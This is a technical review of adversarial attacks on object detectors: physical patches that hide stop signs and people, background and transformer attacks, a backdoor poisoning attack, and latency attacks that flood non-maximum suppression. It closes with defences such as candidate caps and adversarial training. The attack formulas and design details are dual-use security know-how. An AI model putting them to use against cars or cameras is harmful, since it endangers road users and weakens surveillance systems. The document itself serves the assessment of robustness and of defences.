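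Chen and colleagues designed one sign to be labelled "person", another to be labelled "sports ball", and a third to cause any error. They photographed each sign indoors from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The "person" and "sports ball" signs fooled the detector in 93 percent of photographs, and the third sign in 73 percent. The "person" sign produced its intended label in 87 percent of photographs, and the "sports ball" sign in 40 percent. Fainter versions fooled the detector in only 13 to 53 percent. The signs worked poorly at 60 degrees, an angle that the optimisation had not simulated.

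In these rates, an attack succeeds whenever "stop sign" is not the highest-scoring label. The "person" sign succeeded in 14 of the 15 photographs by this measure, but would have succeeded in 12 against a car that brakes for any "stop sign" box.

Chen and colleagues then drove slowly towards the signs in a car park, starting about 60 metres away, with a real stop sign beside each altered one.

| Design | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
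|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any error | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame, so distance or poor light cannot explain why it missed the altered sign next to it.

Eykholt and colleagues attacked YOLO v2, placing and rotating the sign at random during optimisation. They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, since fine detail is lost at a distance. Their poster kept YOLO v2 from detecting the sign in 85.6 percent of frames indoors and 72.5 percent outdoors. Their stickers did about as well indoors (85.0 percent) but worse outdoors, and were much less effective when part of the sign was out of frame. The stickers had not been optimised for Faster R-CNN, but they succeeded against it in 58.9 percent of frames indoors and 18.9 percent outdoors.

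These percentages don't show which attack is more effective, because the tests used different confidence thresholds. In Eykholt and colleagues' tests, Faster R-CNN reported an object only if its confidence reached 80 percent, while Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 30 percent. A sign that lowered the confidence to 60 percent would count as hidden in the first test and detected in the second. Eykholt and colleagues also give no figure for how often the detector missed an ordinary sign filmed in the same places.

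ShapeShifter was unreliable against the seven other detectors for which Chen and colleagues list results. Six of them found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the sign designed to cause any error, and the seventh found one in 12 of the 15. Results for the "person" sign varied more, with detectors still finding a stop sign in anywhere from 1 to 15 photographs. An attacker who does not know which model a car uses could not count on the attack working.

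Such patterns do exist. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a survey by Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), lists 19 physical attacks on detectors of vehicles, signs or people, and 17 on image classifiers, counting one method in both groups. But Lu and colleagues were right that the patterns have to be conspicuous. Wei and colleagues say the same of physical attacks in general, because a camera has to be able to capture the pattern. The need for large changes therefore comes partly from working in the physical world, and can't all be taken as evidence that detectors are robust.

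*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether adversarial stop signs matter. Putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes less skill and effort than making an adversarial one, and cars already have to cope with signs that have blown over or were never there. This is a strong objection to treating the stop sign as a typical threat. The objection is weaker for someone who wants to walk past a surveillance camera undetected, because a bag over the head would attract attention.

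### Patches on people

Wu and colleagues trained patches to hide people, using 10,000 COCO photographs. In each round they ran a detector on a batch of images, pasted the current patch onto every person it found, and adjusted the patch to lower the loss given earlier. They varied the patch's brightness, contrast, rotation and position at random. They wanted a single patch that would work on anyone.

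They also tested a plain grey patch to measure how much of the effect comes simply from covering part of a person. The table gives the average precision for the "person" class. Both versions of Faster R-CNN have the same backbone, but C4 uses features at one scale and FPN at several.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN C4 | Faster R-CNN FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
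| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Random pattern | 53.0 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| Trained on Faster R-CNN C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Trained on Faster R-CNN FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Trained on YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Trained on three detectors | 21.1 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 29.8 |

The grey patch lowered YOLOv2's score from 63.6 to 48.0, and the patch trained on YOLOv2 lowered it to 10.7, so covering the person accounts for about 30 percent of the drop. On Faster R-CNN FPN it accounts for more than half, since the grey patch lowered the score from 82.2 to 50.0 and the best trained patch lowered it to 21.5. Without the grey patch for comparison, the attack on Faster R-CNN would look about twice as strong as it is.

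Patches trained on YOLO worked well on Faster R-CNN, but patches trained on Faster R-CNN worked less well on YOLO. The patch trained on the C4 version of Faster R-CNN left YOLOv3 with a score of 57.6, only 8 points below its score with the grey patch. On the FPN detector, the YOLOv2 patch even beat the patch trained on FPN. An attacker with full knowledge of a model should be able to do at least as well as one without it, so the training on FPN probably stopped at a mediocre pattern. A patch trained on three detectors together did no better than the YOLOv2 patch on any of the four detectors.

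The patches also affected objects they were not designed for. On PASCAL VOC, the "person" patch lowered average precision for televisions from 75.4 to 12.4, while the grey patch lowered it only to 61.8. Wu and colleagues suggest that the "person" patch works on so many classes because people appear in photographs with most kinds of object. But a patch trained to hide horses hid them less well than the grey patch, leaving average precision for horses at 27.9 rather than 22.7.

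The digital tests involved no printer or camera, so Wu and colleagues also printed the patches on posters and took 630 photographs at 15 locations, including some of people without a poster. The trained patches still lowered detection, but less than in the digital tests, and Faster R-CNN FPN was only slightly affected. Holding the YOLOv2 patch upside down made it much less effective, so the detector was responding to that particular pattern, not just to any busy picture.

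To find out why posters were weaker, Wu and colleagues made paper dolls by printing photographs of people and sticking small paper patches on them. The dolls did only slightly better than the posters, even though the prints were accurate. They conclude that most of the loss comes from the camera's image processing, limited resolution and compression.

Fooling detectors with clothing was harder still. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time and did not work well on other detectors. When a detector found the wearer, it often returned several partial boxes, which lowers average precision without hiding anyone. Simulating creased fabric during training made the patches less effective, apparently because it made optimisation harder. FCOS, the detector most vulnerable to the posters, resisted the clothing quite well.

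Wu and colleagues conclude that attacks on detectors can work in the real world but are less reliable than attacks on simple classifiers. They did not test a classifier, so that comparison depends on other research. The sweatshirt results show that a pattern that gets a low score in a digital test can be much less effective when worn.

### Using the area around an object

A detector may be easier to attack in some respects. Because it also relies on pixels outside the box, an attacker may not have to touch the object. Lu and colleagues found an early indication of this reliance in their July 2017 experiment, where YOLO's detection rate fell from 30 to 11 percent when they cropped unaltered photographs down to the stop sign. They took this to mean that the background helps the detector recognise the sign.

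Cues in the background may help a detector recognise a sign whose surface someone has altered. Eykholt and colleagues thought this was probably why their early patterns failed after the sign moved. But the background can also expose the sign to attack, because someone who cannot reach the sign may be able to alter the wall behind it.

Nguyen and colleagues review several attacks of this kind. DPatch can work from a corner of the image, away from the objects. CAP alters the area around an object so that the detector treats the object as background. CAT also changes the labels of "helper" objects that usually appear with the target, such as a car near a stop sign. Another method adds patches to the background to produce false detections.

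DPatch reduced YOLOv3's mAP by only 4 percent, but the test allowed it too few steps. Nguyen and colleagues report that DPatch works better when the patch happens to land on an object, so a patch placed away from objects presumably has a smaller effect than the average. They also cite a finding that two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN resist local patterns better than one-stage detectors, because each feature in a two-stage detector depends on a smaller part of the image.

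Changes in the background barely affected a newer detector. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues report that a detector with a Swin backbone scored 56.7 mAP under DBA, an attack that concentrates on the background. They measured 56.8 mAP for a detector of this type on clean images. Attacks from outside the object are therefore possible but don't work on every detector, so a tester should try them on the specific model in the product.

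### More chances to cause an error

An attacker who would accept any mistake needs only one of the example detector's 8,400 candidates to go wrong. If an attack gave each candidate an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a false box, the chance of at least one false box would be 1 − 0.9999⁸⁴⁰⁰, or 57 percent.

This calculation has the same flaw as the one that favours the detector, because neighbouring candidates share features and tend to be wrong together. Physical tests suggest that false objects aren't especially easy to create. Eykholt and colleagues put copies of a sticker on an office wall and a cupboard, and YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25 to 79 percent of frames, depending on the video. They had spent less time on this attack than on hiding signs, which may partly explain its lower success rate.

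A digital attacker can also damage every detection with a single change to the whole image. Yahn and colleagues presented an attack of this kind, AFOG, at the ICCV conference in 2025. They aimed it mainly at detection transformers, the family that includes DETR. AFOG builds the attacked image as

x′ = Π[x + A ⊙ P]

where P is the perturbation, A is a map with one weight for each pixel, ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and Π keeps each change within the budget. The attack adjusts both P and A over ten steps, using the sum of the box loss and the class loss. The map strengthens the perturbation where it has the most effect, which is sometimes in an unexpected place, such as the sky above a boat. Adding it improved the attack by 15 percent on average.

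Yahn and colleagues attacked 12 transformers on COCO, limiting the changes to each image to about 8 brightness levels. The table gives mAP for five of the models under the general attack and under versions that make a model miss objects or detect ones that aren't there.

| Detector | Parameters | Clean | General attack | Hiding objects | Inventing objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 40 million | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
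| AlignDETR | 48 million | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Swin-L | 217 million | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| DETA | 219 million | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| EVA | 1,037 million | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |

DETA withstood the general attack much better than DETR, keeping 41 percent of its clean score while DETR kept only 10 percent. When the attacker changed the loss to hide objects, DETA's score fell to 3.7, and none of the 12 detectors scored above 5.1. Testing with only the general attack would therefore have overstated DETA's robustness.

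These results can't show whether spare candidates make a detector harder to fool. DETR's one-to-one pairing of queries and objects should leave it with fewer strong spare candidates than a detector that relies on NMS, which might make it easier to fool. AFOG also left the older designs near zero on PASCAL VOC, with YOLOv3 at 2.28 mAP, SSD at 0.50 and Faster R-CNN at 2.38. Every design scored too close to zero for a useful comparison, and the test images differed.

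AFOG failed on some images. In the most common failure, the detector still found the main subject, such as a person. AFOG requires the model's weights and direct control of the pixels. An attack took about 1.5 seconds per image on DETR and 54 seconds on EVA, using an Nvidia A100.

### Attacks prepared on a different model

Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD, an attack designed to work across models, to test how well black-box attacks transfer between detectors. They first used each of seven detectors in turn to prepare attacks on the others. The average drop in mAP ranged from 4.4 percent for a small YOLOv3 to 11.1 percent for RetinaNet. When the attacker used that model's own weights, the same small YOLOv3 lost 43.4 percent, the most of any model in the test, so resistance to transferred attacks is a poor guide to resistance against an attacker who has the weights.

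DETR's score fell by only 8 percent in these tests, even when the attacker had its weights, and Nguyen and colleagues call it relatively robust. This result seems to reflect EBAD's limits more than DETR's robustness. AFOG cut DETR's score by 90 percent with a smaller budget. EBAD tries to change labels and does not directly aim to lower mAP, and after several steps its changes averaged only about half the permitted size.

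Nguyen and colleagues then prepared attacks on groups of models and tried them on a wider range of detectors. They report 26 detectors, but their results list 23. Some were vision-language models such as GLIP and Grounding DINO, which learn from images together with text. As a baseline, they measured the effect of random noise with the same budget of 10 levels.

| Detector | mAP drop from random noise | Attack prepared on two models | Attack prepared on four models |
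|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 5.3% | 15.1% | 23.3% |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 5.5% | 16.6% | 25.5% |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | 2.4% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| RTMDet-X | 3.8% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| GLIP (Swin-L) | 1.9% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 2.5% | 4.1% | 6.1% |

Random noise alone causes between a fifth and two-fifths of the drop that the four-model attack produces on these detectors. The attack was stronger when the models in the attacker's group were more varied.

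Nguyen and colleagues conclude that newer detectors are more robust, perhaps because of their design or larger training sets. Their results mostly fit this pattern, but the old YOLOv3 with a small MobileNet backbone lost slightly less than RTMDet-X. Newer detectors may also do well because they have less in common with the models used to prepare the attack. The results for one GLIP model give this explanation some support. It lost 7.1 percent to an attack prepared on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, but 12.9 percent to one prepared on GLIP and YOLOv3. An attacker who keeps up with new models would probably narrow the gap.

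The attack reduced accuracy most on small objects. When it was prepared on two models, Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) lost 27.2 percent of its mAP on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and 13.5 percent on those larger than 96 by 96. We would expect this from the many-candidates argument, since fewer candidates cover a small object. But a small object also has fewer pixels to recognise it by, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The stop sign in the example is 26 pixels across when it reaches the network, so it would be in the more vulnerable group.

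### Physical attacks on 48 detectors

Physical tests are difficult to compare because no two photographs have exactly the same light, angle and distance. *PADetBench* (2024) avoids this by using CARLA, a driving simulator, to repeat the same weather, distances and camera angles for each attack. It applies 20 published physical attacks to simulated cars and pedestrians and measures the recall of 48 detectors.

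On vehicles, the attacks lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50 percent. The strongest attack, ACTIVE, had a success rate above 70 percent, while others stayed below 20 percent. On people, average recall fell by less than 20 percent, and most attacks had success rates below 20 percent. Some rates were negative, meaning the detectors found more people with the pattern than without it.

*PADetBench* suggests that the attacks on vehicles did better because their designers optimised them for three-dimensional surfaces, while most patterns for people were flat patches that work only from certain angles. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that patterns worked less well on clothing than on posters. EfficientNet, RTMDet and the YOLO series were among the most robust detectors. Detectors that were accurate on clean images were not always robust.

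The benchmark uses patterns that researchers had already made for particular, often older, models. It measures how well those patterns work on other models, not what an attacker could do by designing a new one for YOLOv8 or RTMDet. That is the right test for a company worried about someone downloading and printing a known pattern, but a company facing a determined attacker who has the weights should expect worse results.

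### Comparing a classifier and a detector fairly

Nguyen and colleagues, Yahn and colleagues and *PADetBench* compare detectors only with each other, so they cannot show whether a classifier would have done better or worse. The 2017 comparison included both types of model, but its signs were made to fool only the classifier.

A fairer test would compare a classifier and a detector with the same backbone, such as the two kinds of YOLO26 model, on images with one main object. The tester would attack both with full knowledge of their weights, starting with a budget below one brightness level and gradually raising it. Starting at 8 levels would reveal little, because strong attacks already bring many detectors' accuracy close to zero at that budget. The tester would then report the smallest budget at which each model fails.

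The tester would need to run this comparison once for each attack goal. If the goal is to remove the correct label from one large object, fooling the detector will probably take a somewhat larger change to the image than fooling the classifier, because the attack has to suppress all of the detector's candidate boxes for that object. If any false or missing box counts as a success, the detector will probably fail at a smaller change than the classifier.

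## Checking how candidate boxes are filtered

Detectors filter candidate boxes with a confidence threshold and NMS, which ordinary image classifiers don't have. An attacker can try to get wrong boxes past these two steps, or give them so much work that the list of detections arrives late.

### Shrinking boxes so that NMS keeps them

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) identifies duplicate boxes only by their overlap. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) exploits this by shrinking a detector's boxes until they hardly overlap, so NMS keeps nearly all of them.

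Neighbouring cells in YOLO26's finest grid have centres 8 pixels apart. Two candidates from such cells on the nearer car normally both predict the whole car, which is 110 pixels wide and 70 tall at the network's input. Even if one box sat 8 pixels to the side of the other, they would share 7,140 of the 8,260 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.86, and NMS would delete one of them.

Suppose an attack shrinks each box to a 12-pixel square around its cell centre. The two boxes share 4 × 12 = 48 of the 240 pixels they cover together, so their IoU is 0.2 and NMS keeps both. If the squares are 8 pixels wide, they only touch, and the IoU is 0. If all 20 candidates on the car came from this grid, the detector would report 20 separate cars, all with boxes too small to fit the real one.

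Daedalus changes the image to lower the average of this quantity over the candidates:

(s − 1)² + (wh / WH)²

Here s is a candidate's confidence, w and h are the width and height of its box, and W and H are those of the image. The first term gets candidates past the confidence threshold, and the second shrinks their boxes. Wang, Li and colleagues also tried directly lowering the overlap between every pair of boxes, but that took 40 minutes per image instead of 22 and succeeded less often.

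In a test of the attack, YOLOv3 returned 812 boxes for 100 clean images (about 8 per image) and 286,469 for the attacked versions (about 2,865 per image). At least 90 percent of the boxes were false even at the weakest setting, and up to 99.9 percent were false at stronger ones. Mean average precision (mAP) fell to 0 at all but the weakest settings.

Varying the filter's overlap threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 helped little. A lower threshold would delete more boxes, but no threshold can delete boxes that don't overlap. Soft-NMS, a variant that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, also failed.

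Wang, Li and colleagues then tried discarding every box smaller than about 4,170 square pixels, roughly a 65-pixel square. This barely changed the results, perhaps because shrinking boxes below that size hardly lowers the second term of the formula. A box that covers half the image adds 0.25 to that term, but a 65-pixel square in YOLOv3's 416-pixel input adds less than 0.001. The size limit would also have removed the 26-pixel stop sign.

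Ultralytics software now returns at most 300 boxes by default. This limit would shorten the list, but false boxes could still fill most of it because the attack pushes their confidence towards 1.

Printed posters also worked, but only at close range. The largest was effective up to 1.8 metres from the camera and within about 20 degrees of straight ahead. That could be enough to confuse a camera in a stock cabinet, the use Wang, Li and colleagues demonstrated, but not one in an approaching car.

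They also estimate that one image designed to fool YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet together could break 54.9 percent of the 1,696 detection projects they found on GitHub. This estimate is too high because it counts every project that uses one of the three designs, and many may have trained their own weights.

### Flooding NMS to cause delay

Because NMS compares boxes in pairs, 101 candidates can require 5,050 comparisons and 19,000 can require about 180 million.

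Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, use this to slow YOLO detectors while leaving the real objects in the output, so that nobody notices. They compute one perturbation in advance that works on every frame, so it can be used on live video. Their loss has three parts:

- The first raises the confidence of candidates below the threshold, and stops once they reach it.
- The second shrinks the boxes, as in Daedalus.
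- The third keeps a box close to each object that the detector found in the clean image.

The first and third parts conflict, so the attacker has to balance them. On driving images, a moderate setting raised the number of candidates that YOLOv5s sent to NMS from 80 to 9,000 and the NMS time from 2.2 to 13 milliseconds. The detector still found 77 percent of the original objects. The strongest setting raised the number of candidates to 19,200 and the NMS time to 37.1 milliseconds, but the detector found only 18 percent of the original objects.

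Shapira and colleagues report two headline results. In one, total time increased by 45 percent with 77 percent of objects preserved. In the other, a video slowed from about 40 frames per second to 16. The video test used the strongest setting, so a slowdown of that size would come with most objects missing. They describe the slowdown as a 251 percent increase, but the processing time rose from 12.3 to 31 seconds, a 152 percent increase.

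The phantom candidates mostly appeared near the edges of the picture, where images from a car's camera show sky or road. On PASCAL VOC, where objects can be anywhere in the image, the moderate setting produced only 3,000 candidates. Random noise of the same strength didn't slow the detector.

A perturbation made for YOLOv5s did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but it made them miss most objects. YOLOv3 was left with only 10 candidates per image and found 10 percent of the original objects, while YOLOv4 was left with 5 candidates and found 5 percent. Training the perturbation on all three models together produced more than 11,000 candidates on each.

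An attack on speed can work even if NMS removes the extra boxes. In *Event Burst Trigger*, Baek, Lee and Lee (2026) poison the training data of SpikeYOLO, a detector for cameras that record changes in brightness instead of full frames. They add a trigger to some training examples and label the area around it with many overlapping boxes for objects that don't exist. When the trigger appears later, the detector produces many candidate boxes, NMS removes most of them, and the final list looks normal.

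The attack made NMS take up to 38 times as long, and a common backdoor test did not reliably detect it. Baek and colleagues say accuracy was largely preserved, with mAP down by less than 0.099. That could be a loss of almost 10 points on the 0-to-100 scale used elsewhere, which a buyer might notice.

### How much time the extra boxes cost

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Overload* that the worst-case running time of NMS grows quadratically with the number of boxes. Shapira and colleagues wrongly describe the growth as factorial, which would make even 101 boxes impossible to process.

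They split NMS into four steps. Discarding weak candidates takes time proportional to their number, and sorting the rest takes slightly more than that. Computing the overlaps and deleting the duplicates both take quadratic time. Below a certain number of boxes, which depends on the hardware, fixed overheads dominate and the time hardly changes. Above it, the time is roughly

T = s(n² + bn)

where n is the number of boxes entering NMS, b is the number leaving it, and s depends on the hardware. Since b can't exceed n, keeping every box takes at most twice as long as deleting almost all of them. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore saw little point in shrinking boxes or keeping them apart. Overload just raises the candidates' confidence and concentrates on parts of the image that have few boxes so far.

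Chen, Chen and colleagues tested the attack on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras. It slowed YOLOv5s by a factor of 13, from about 16 milliseconds per image to roughly 210, or fewer than five frames per second. The smaller YOLOv5n slowed by a factor of 11. They summarise these results as a tenfold increase in processing time. The attack needs the model's weights and a separate perturbation for every image, and they concede that full knowledge of the model seems impractical in the real world.

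The effect is much smaller on a desktop graphics card. *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, by Xia, Gao and Shi, presents Groundswell, which leaves a horizontal band across the middle of the picture unchanged. In their driving images, a band covering 30 percent of the picture contained more than 71 percent of the objects. A wider band protects more real detections but leaves less room for phantoms. The table gives their results on an Nvidia RTX 3090, with times in milliseconds.

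| Detector and setting | Candidates entering NMS | NMS time | Total time | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, clean | 101 | 1.7 | 15.2 | 100% |
| YOLOv5s, strongest attack | 19,000 | 30.7 | 41.4 | 18% |
| YOLOv5s, stealthiest attack | 13,000 | 11.6 | 24.0 | 64% |
| YOLOv8s, clean | 52 | 1.5 | 12.8 | 100% |
| YOLOv8s, strongest attack | 6,400 | 5.2 | 18.2 | 21% |
| YOLO11s, clean | 50 | 1.6 | 15.3 | 100% |
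| YOLO11s, strongest attack | 7,500 | 6.4 | 20.9 | 9% |

On YOLOv5s, the strongest attack multiplied the number of possible pairs of boxes by about 36,000, the NMS time by 18 and the total time by 2.7. Xia and colleagues report a 250 percent increase in total time, but the increase calculated from their figures is 172 percent. NMS time grew much less than the number of pairs because the graphics card compares many pairs at once, and the first few thousand boxes add little to its fixed overheads. Total time grew even less because the network itself takes about as long as before.

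Once the GPU is busy, NMS time grows with the number of candidate pairs. Going from 13,000 to 19,000 candidates roughly doubles the pairs, and NMS took 2.6 times as long.

The newer detectors, YOLOv8 and YOLO11, slowed less because they have fewer candidate boxes to send to the filtering step. For a 640-pixel input, they predict one box per grid cell, or 8,400 in total, while YOLOv5 predicts three per cell, or 25,200. The newer detectors therefore have about one-ninth as many possible pairs of boxes to compare.

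Xia and colleagues use a limit of 30 milliseconds for self-driving cars. The strongest attack on YOLOv5s exceeded this limit, as did an intermediate setting that took 38.4 milliseconds and preserved 38 percent of the objects. The stealthiest setting stayed within the limit, as did every attack on YOLOv8s and YOLO11s.

All of these tests were digital. Xia and colleagues suggest putting the pattern on the lens as a sticker or projecting it in front of the car, but they did not try either. Lighting would probably matter, because when they darkened the images by a fifth of the full brightness range, the number of candidates fell from about 15,500 to 6,100. Training the pattern for varying brightness raised the number in the darkened images to about 9,600.

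### Do the delays matter in practice?

Monteuuis and colleagues make the strongest objection to this research in their 2025 paper *Latency NMS Attacks*. They built a test framework called EVADE, applied it to Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, a successor to Phantom Sponges, and Overload, and concluded that these attacks, in their current form, "are just fantasy".

The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) reviews the tests in detail. EVADE covered 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms, three model formats and three datasets. The attacks did not carry over to other YOLO versions, or even to other sizes of the same version, so an attacker would have to know the exact model. The universal perturbations also stopped working on a different dataset, even when both datasets showed road scenes. The attacks still worked after a change of model format,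 and Overload also worked on models whose numbers were stored at lower precision, a common practice among developers.

Monteuuis and colleagues then asked how many boxes an attacker would need to make a product miss its deadline, which they set at 100 to 500 milliseconds depending on the application. They concluded that no YOLO model in the study could produce enough boxes if NMS ran on a graphics processor. With NMS on an ordinary processor, the processing time under attack could reach two seconds for YOLOv5, but it stayed below 500 milliseconds for YOLOv8 because that model has fewer candidate boxes. They also found that the original attacks had allowed up to 30,000 boxes on the final list, while the usual default limit is 300.

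Gu, Gao and colleagues accept much of this but make two objections. One is that Monteuuis and colleagues calculated their conclusion about hardware instead of running every attack on every platform. They timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and compared the resulting curves with the deadlines.

The other objection concerns the main remedy, which lowered the limit on the final list from 300 boxes to 10. Under attack, the detector then returned 6 to 8 boxes instead of 152 to 300. But Ultralytics software applies this limit after NMS has finished, so the smaller count doesn't show whether NMS ran any faster. If 19,000 candidates enter, NMS may still compare 180 million pairs before the software cuts the list to 10.

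The choice of deadline also explains part of the disagreement. Groundswell's 41.4 milliseconds exceeds a limit of 30 milliseconds but is well within one of 100. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 0.7 metres in the 26 milliseconds that Groundswell adds. A deadline of 500 milliseconds may suit a shop camera, but it seems long for a car that has to brake, because the car would travel 14 metres in that time.

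Two results are harder to reconcile with EVADE. Overload's 210 milliseconds on a Jetson NX would miss a 100-millisecond deadline, although differences in the NMS software or where it ran could explain that. Shapira and colleagues trained the perturbation for their video test on one set of road images and slowed the detector on another, but EVADE did not find this kind of transfer. Their perturbation was strong and lost most of the real detections, so it may have had more room to weaken on new images and still work.

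EVADE also left out DetStorm, an attack that projects patterns into the scene, because DetStorm's code was not public. Gu, Gao and colleagues cite delays of up to 8.1 seconds from this attack. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, but they haven't tested this.

For a recent YOLO model that runs NMS on a desktop graphics card, delay looks like a minor risk. It is more serious for YOLOv5 on a small device or with NMS on an ordinary processor, especially if attackers can download the product's weights. An assessor can find out how serious the risk is for a particular product without running an attack, by timing its NMS step on the largest number of boxes the model can produce.

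### Limiting the boxes that enter NMS

A cap on the number of candidates entering NMS limits the work directly. Ultralytics software has such a cap, but Gu, Gao and colleagues note that the default of 30,000 never takes effect because YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 cannot produce that many candidates. For a model that produces 8,400 candidates, lowering the cap to 1,000 would reduce the worst case from 35 million pairs of boxes to compare to about 500,000.

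Capping the number of candidates may lose real objects in a crowded scene. The example frame had 46 candidates for six boxes. At that rate, a cap of 1,000 candidates leaves room for about 130 objects, which is plenty for most roads but perhaps not for a camera that counts people in a stadium. *Can't Slow me Down* argues that no single cap suits every application, because a high one lets phantoms through and a low one rejects real objects.

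An attacker can also exploit the cap on candidates. If the cap keeps the candidates with the highest confidence, enough phantoms ranked above a real stop sign will push the sign out, so an attack meant to slow the detector also makes it miss real objects. The published version of Phantom Sponges would be poor at this because it stops raising a phantom's confidence at the threshold of 0.25, and most real objects would rank higher. An attacker who knew about the cap would presumably raise the phantoms' confidence further.

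Raising the confidence threshold works in a similar way. Phantoms that barely pass 0.25 would fail at 0.4, but so would the bicycle in the example frame, which scored 0.31. The attacker could also design the perturbation for the new threshold.

NMS could do less work if it stopped as soon as it reached the cap on finished boxes. Selecting 300 boxes from 19,000 candidates would then take at most 300 × 19,000 = 5.7 million comparisons, about 3 percent of the full number. According to Gu, Gao and colleagues, the NMS routine that Ultralytics uses finds every surviving box before shortening the list. Stopping early would return the same 300 boxes, so the main drawback is the work of writing and testing new code.

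A time limit on NMS is simpler but worse for a car. Ultralytics software can abandon the remaining images in a batch when NMS takes too long, which leaves the frame with no result or an incomplete one. Shapira and colleagues point out that this is what the attacker wanted.

### Training against phantom boxes

Another approach is to train the network to produce fewer phantoms. Wang, Wang and colleagues work out how many boxes the hardware can handle and then train the detector on attacked images to keep it within that number. Their time budget is

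α n² / S + β n / B < T − T_network

where n is the number of candidates, S is how fast the processor computes overlaps, B is how fast data moves between the graphics processor and the main processor, and α and β are constants from measurements. T is the time available for one frame, and T_network is the part the network uses. At 30 frames per second, T is 33.3 milliseconds.

The two terms on the left describe different bottlenecks. Small devices have few processing cores, so computing the overlaps takes most of the time. Desktop cards compute them quickly but then must send the results to the main processor, which decides which boxes to delete. A faster graphics card therefore helps less than expected. Groundswell slowed YOLOv5s from 8.6 to 39.6 milliseconds on an RTX 4080, about as badly as on an RTX 3080, where the time rose from 10.5 to 46.4 milliseconds.

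By Groundswell's figures, YOLOv5s on the RTX 3090 needs about 13.5 milliseconds apart from NMS, so a 30-millisecond limit leaves 16.5 for filtering. In Xia and colleagues' tests, NMS took 16.9 milliseconds to filter 15,500 candidates produced by another attack. To meet the limit, the detector would therefore have to keep the number of candidates at or slightly below 15,000.

To limit the number of candidate boxes, Wang, Wang and colleagues train the detector on images altered to raise the objectness loss, which closely matches what latency attacks do. They weight the background more heavily because phantom objects appear there first and require smaller pixel changes. On a Jetson Orin NX, the trained detector ran at 43 frames per second under attack, compared with 13 for an ordinary detector.

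The developer has to retrain the model, which then loses some accuracy on clean images. Retraining makes a flood of candidate boxes less likely but does not limit their number, so an attack that the training did not cover could still exceed the budget.

Cleaning the image before it reaches the network avoids the need to retrain it. Gu, Gao and colleagues cite a resizing method that cut the NMS time of an attacked YOLOv5 model by 90 percent. In EVADE, JPEG compression removed most of the phantoms from a small YOLOv8 model, although 55 boxes remained under the Overload attack, and compression worked less consistently on other models. These results are encouraging, but for latency attacks on detectors, the survey found no defence that researchers had tested against an attack redesigned to get around it.

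### Constant-time NMS and what the running time reveals

The running time of NMS can also reveal roughly how many candidates passed the threshold, even if the detector returns only a finished list. This could help a black-box attacker who measures how long the detector takes to answer. To hide the stop sign, for example, the attacker has to suppress all five of its candidates, and the list looks the same until the last one is gone. A change in running time could show before then that the attack is making progress.

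Gu, Gao and colleagues report that researchers have used such timing signals to improve black-box attacks on detectors. With only a few dozen boxes, though, fixed overheads would hide most of the timing difference. The signal should be clearest when the number of candidates changes by hundreds or thousands, or when NMS runs on a slow processor.

Constant-time NMS would remove the leak by doing the same amount of work for every frame. It would also make flooding pointless, since extra boxes could not add any delay. But every frame would then take as long as the worst one, so the slowdown that flooding causes would become permanent. On the RTX 3090, YOLOv5s would always take 41 milliseconds or more per frame instead of 15, and YOLOv8s would take about 18 instead of 13.

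A low cap on the number of candidates makes it more practical to do the full work every time. If NMS never handles more than 1,000 boxes, this may add little processing time on a graphics card. The timing would still vary somewhat, because memory access and other programs on the same processor also affect it.

### Doing without NMS

A detector without NMS has no pairwise box comparison for an attacker to overload. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues tried to flood YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR with false objects, and the detectors' own running time stayed within 1 percent of normal. Shrinking boxes, as Daedalus does, is also pointless against these detectors because they never use overlap to decide which boxes to keep.

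Removing NMS slightly reduces accuracy, and some chips can't run NMS-free output. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that companies would also have to change older software on devices already in use.

False boxes can still fill all 300 places on the list and overload the tracker that receives them.

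## Following wrong boxes into trackers and finished products

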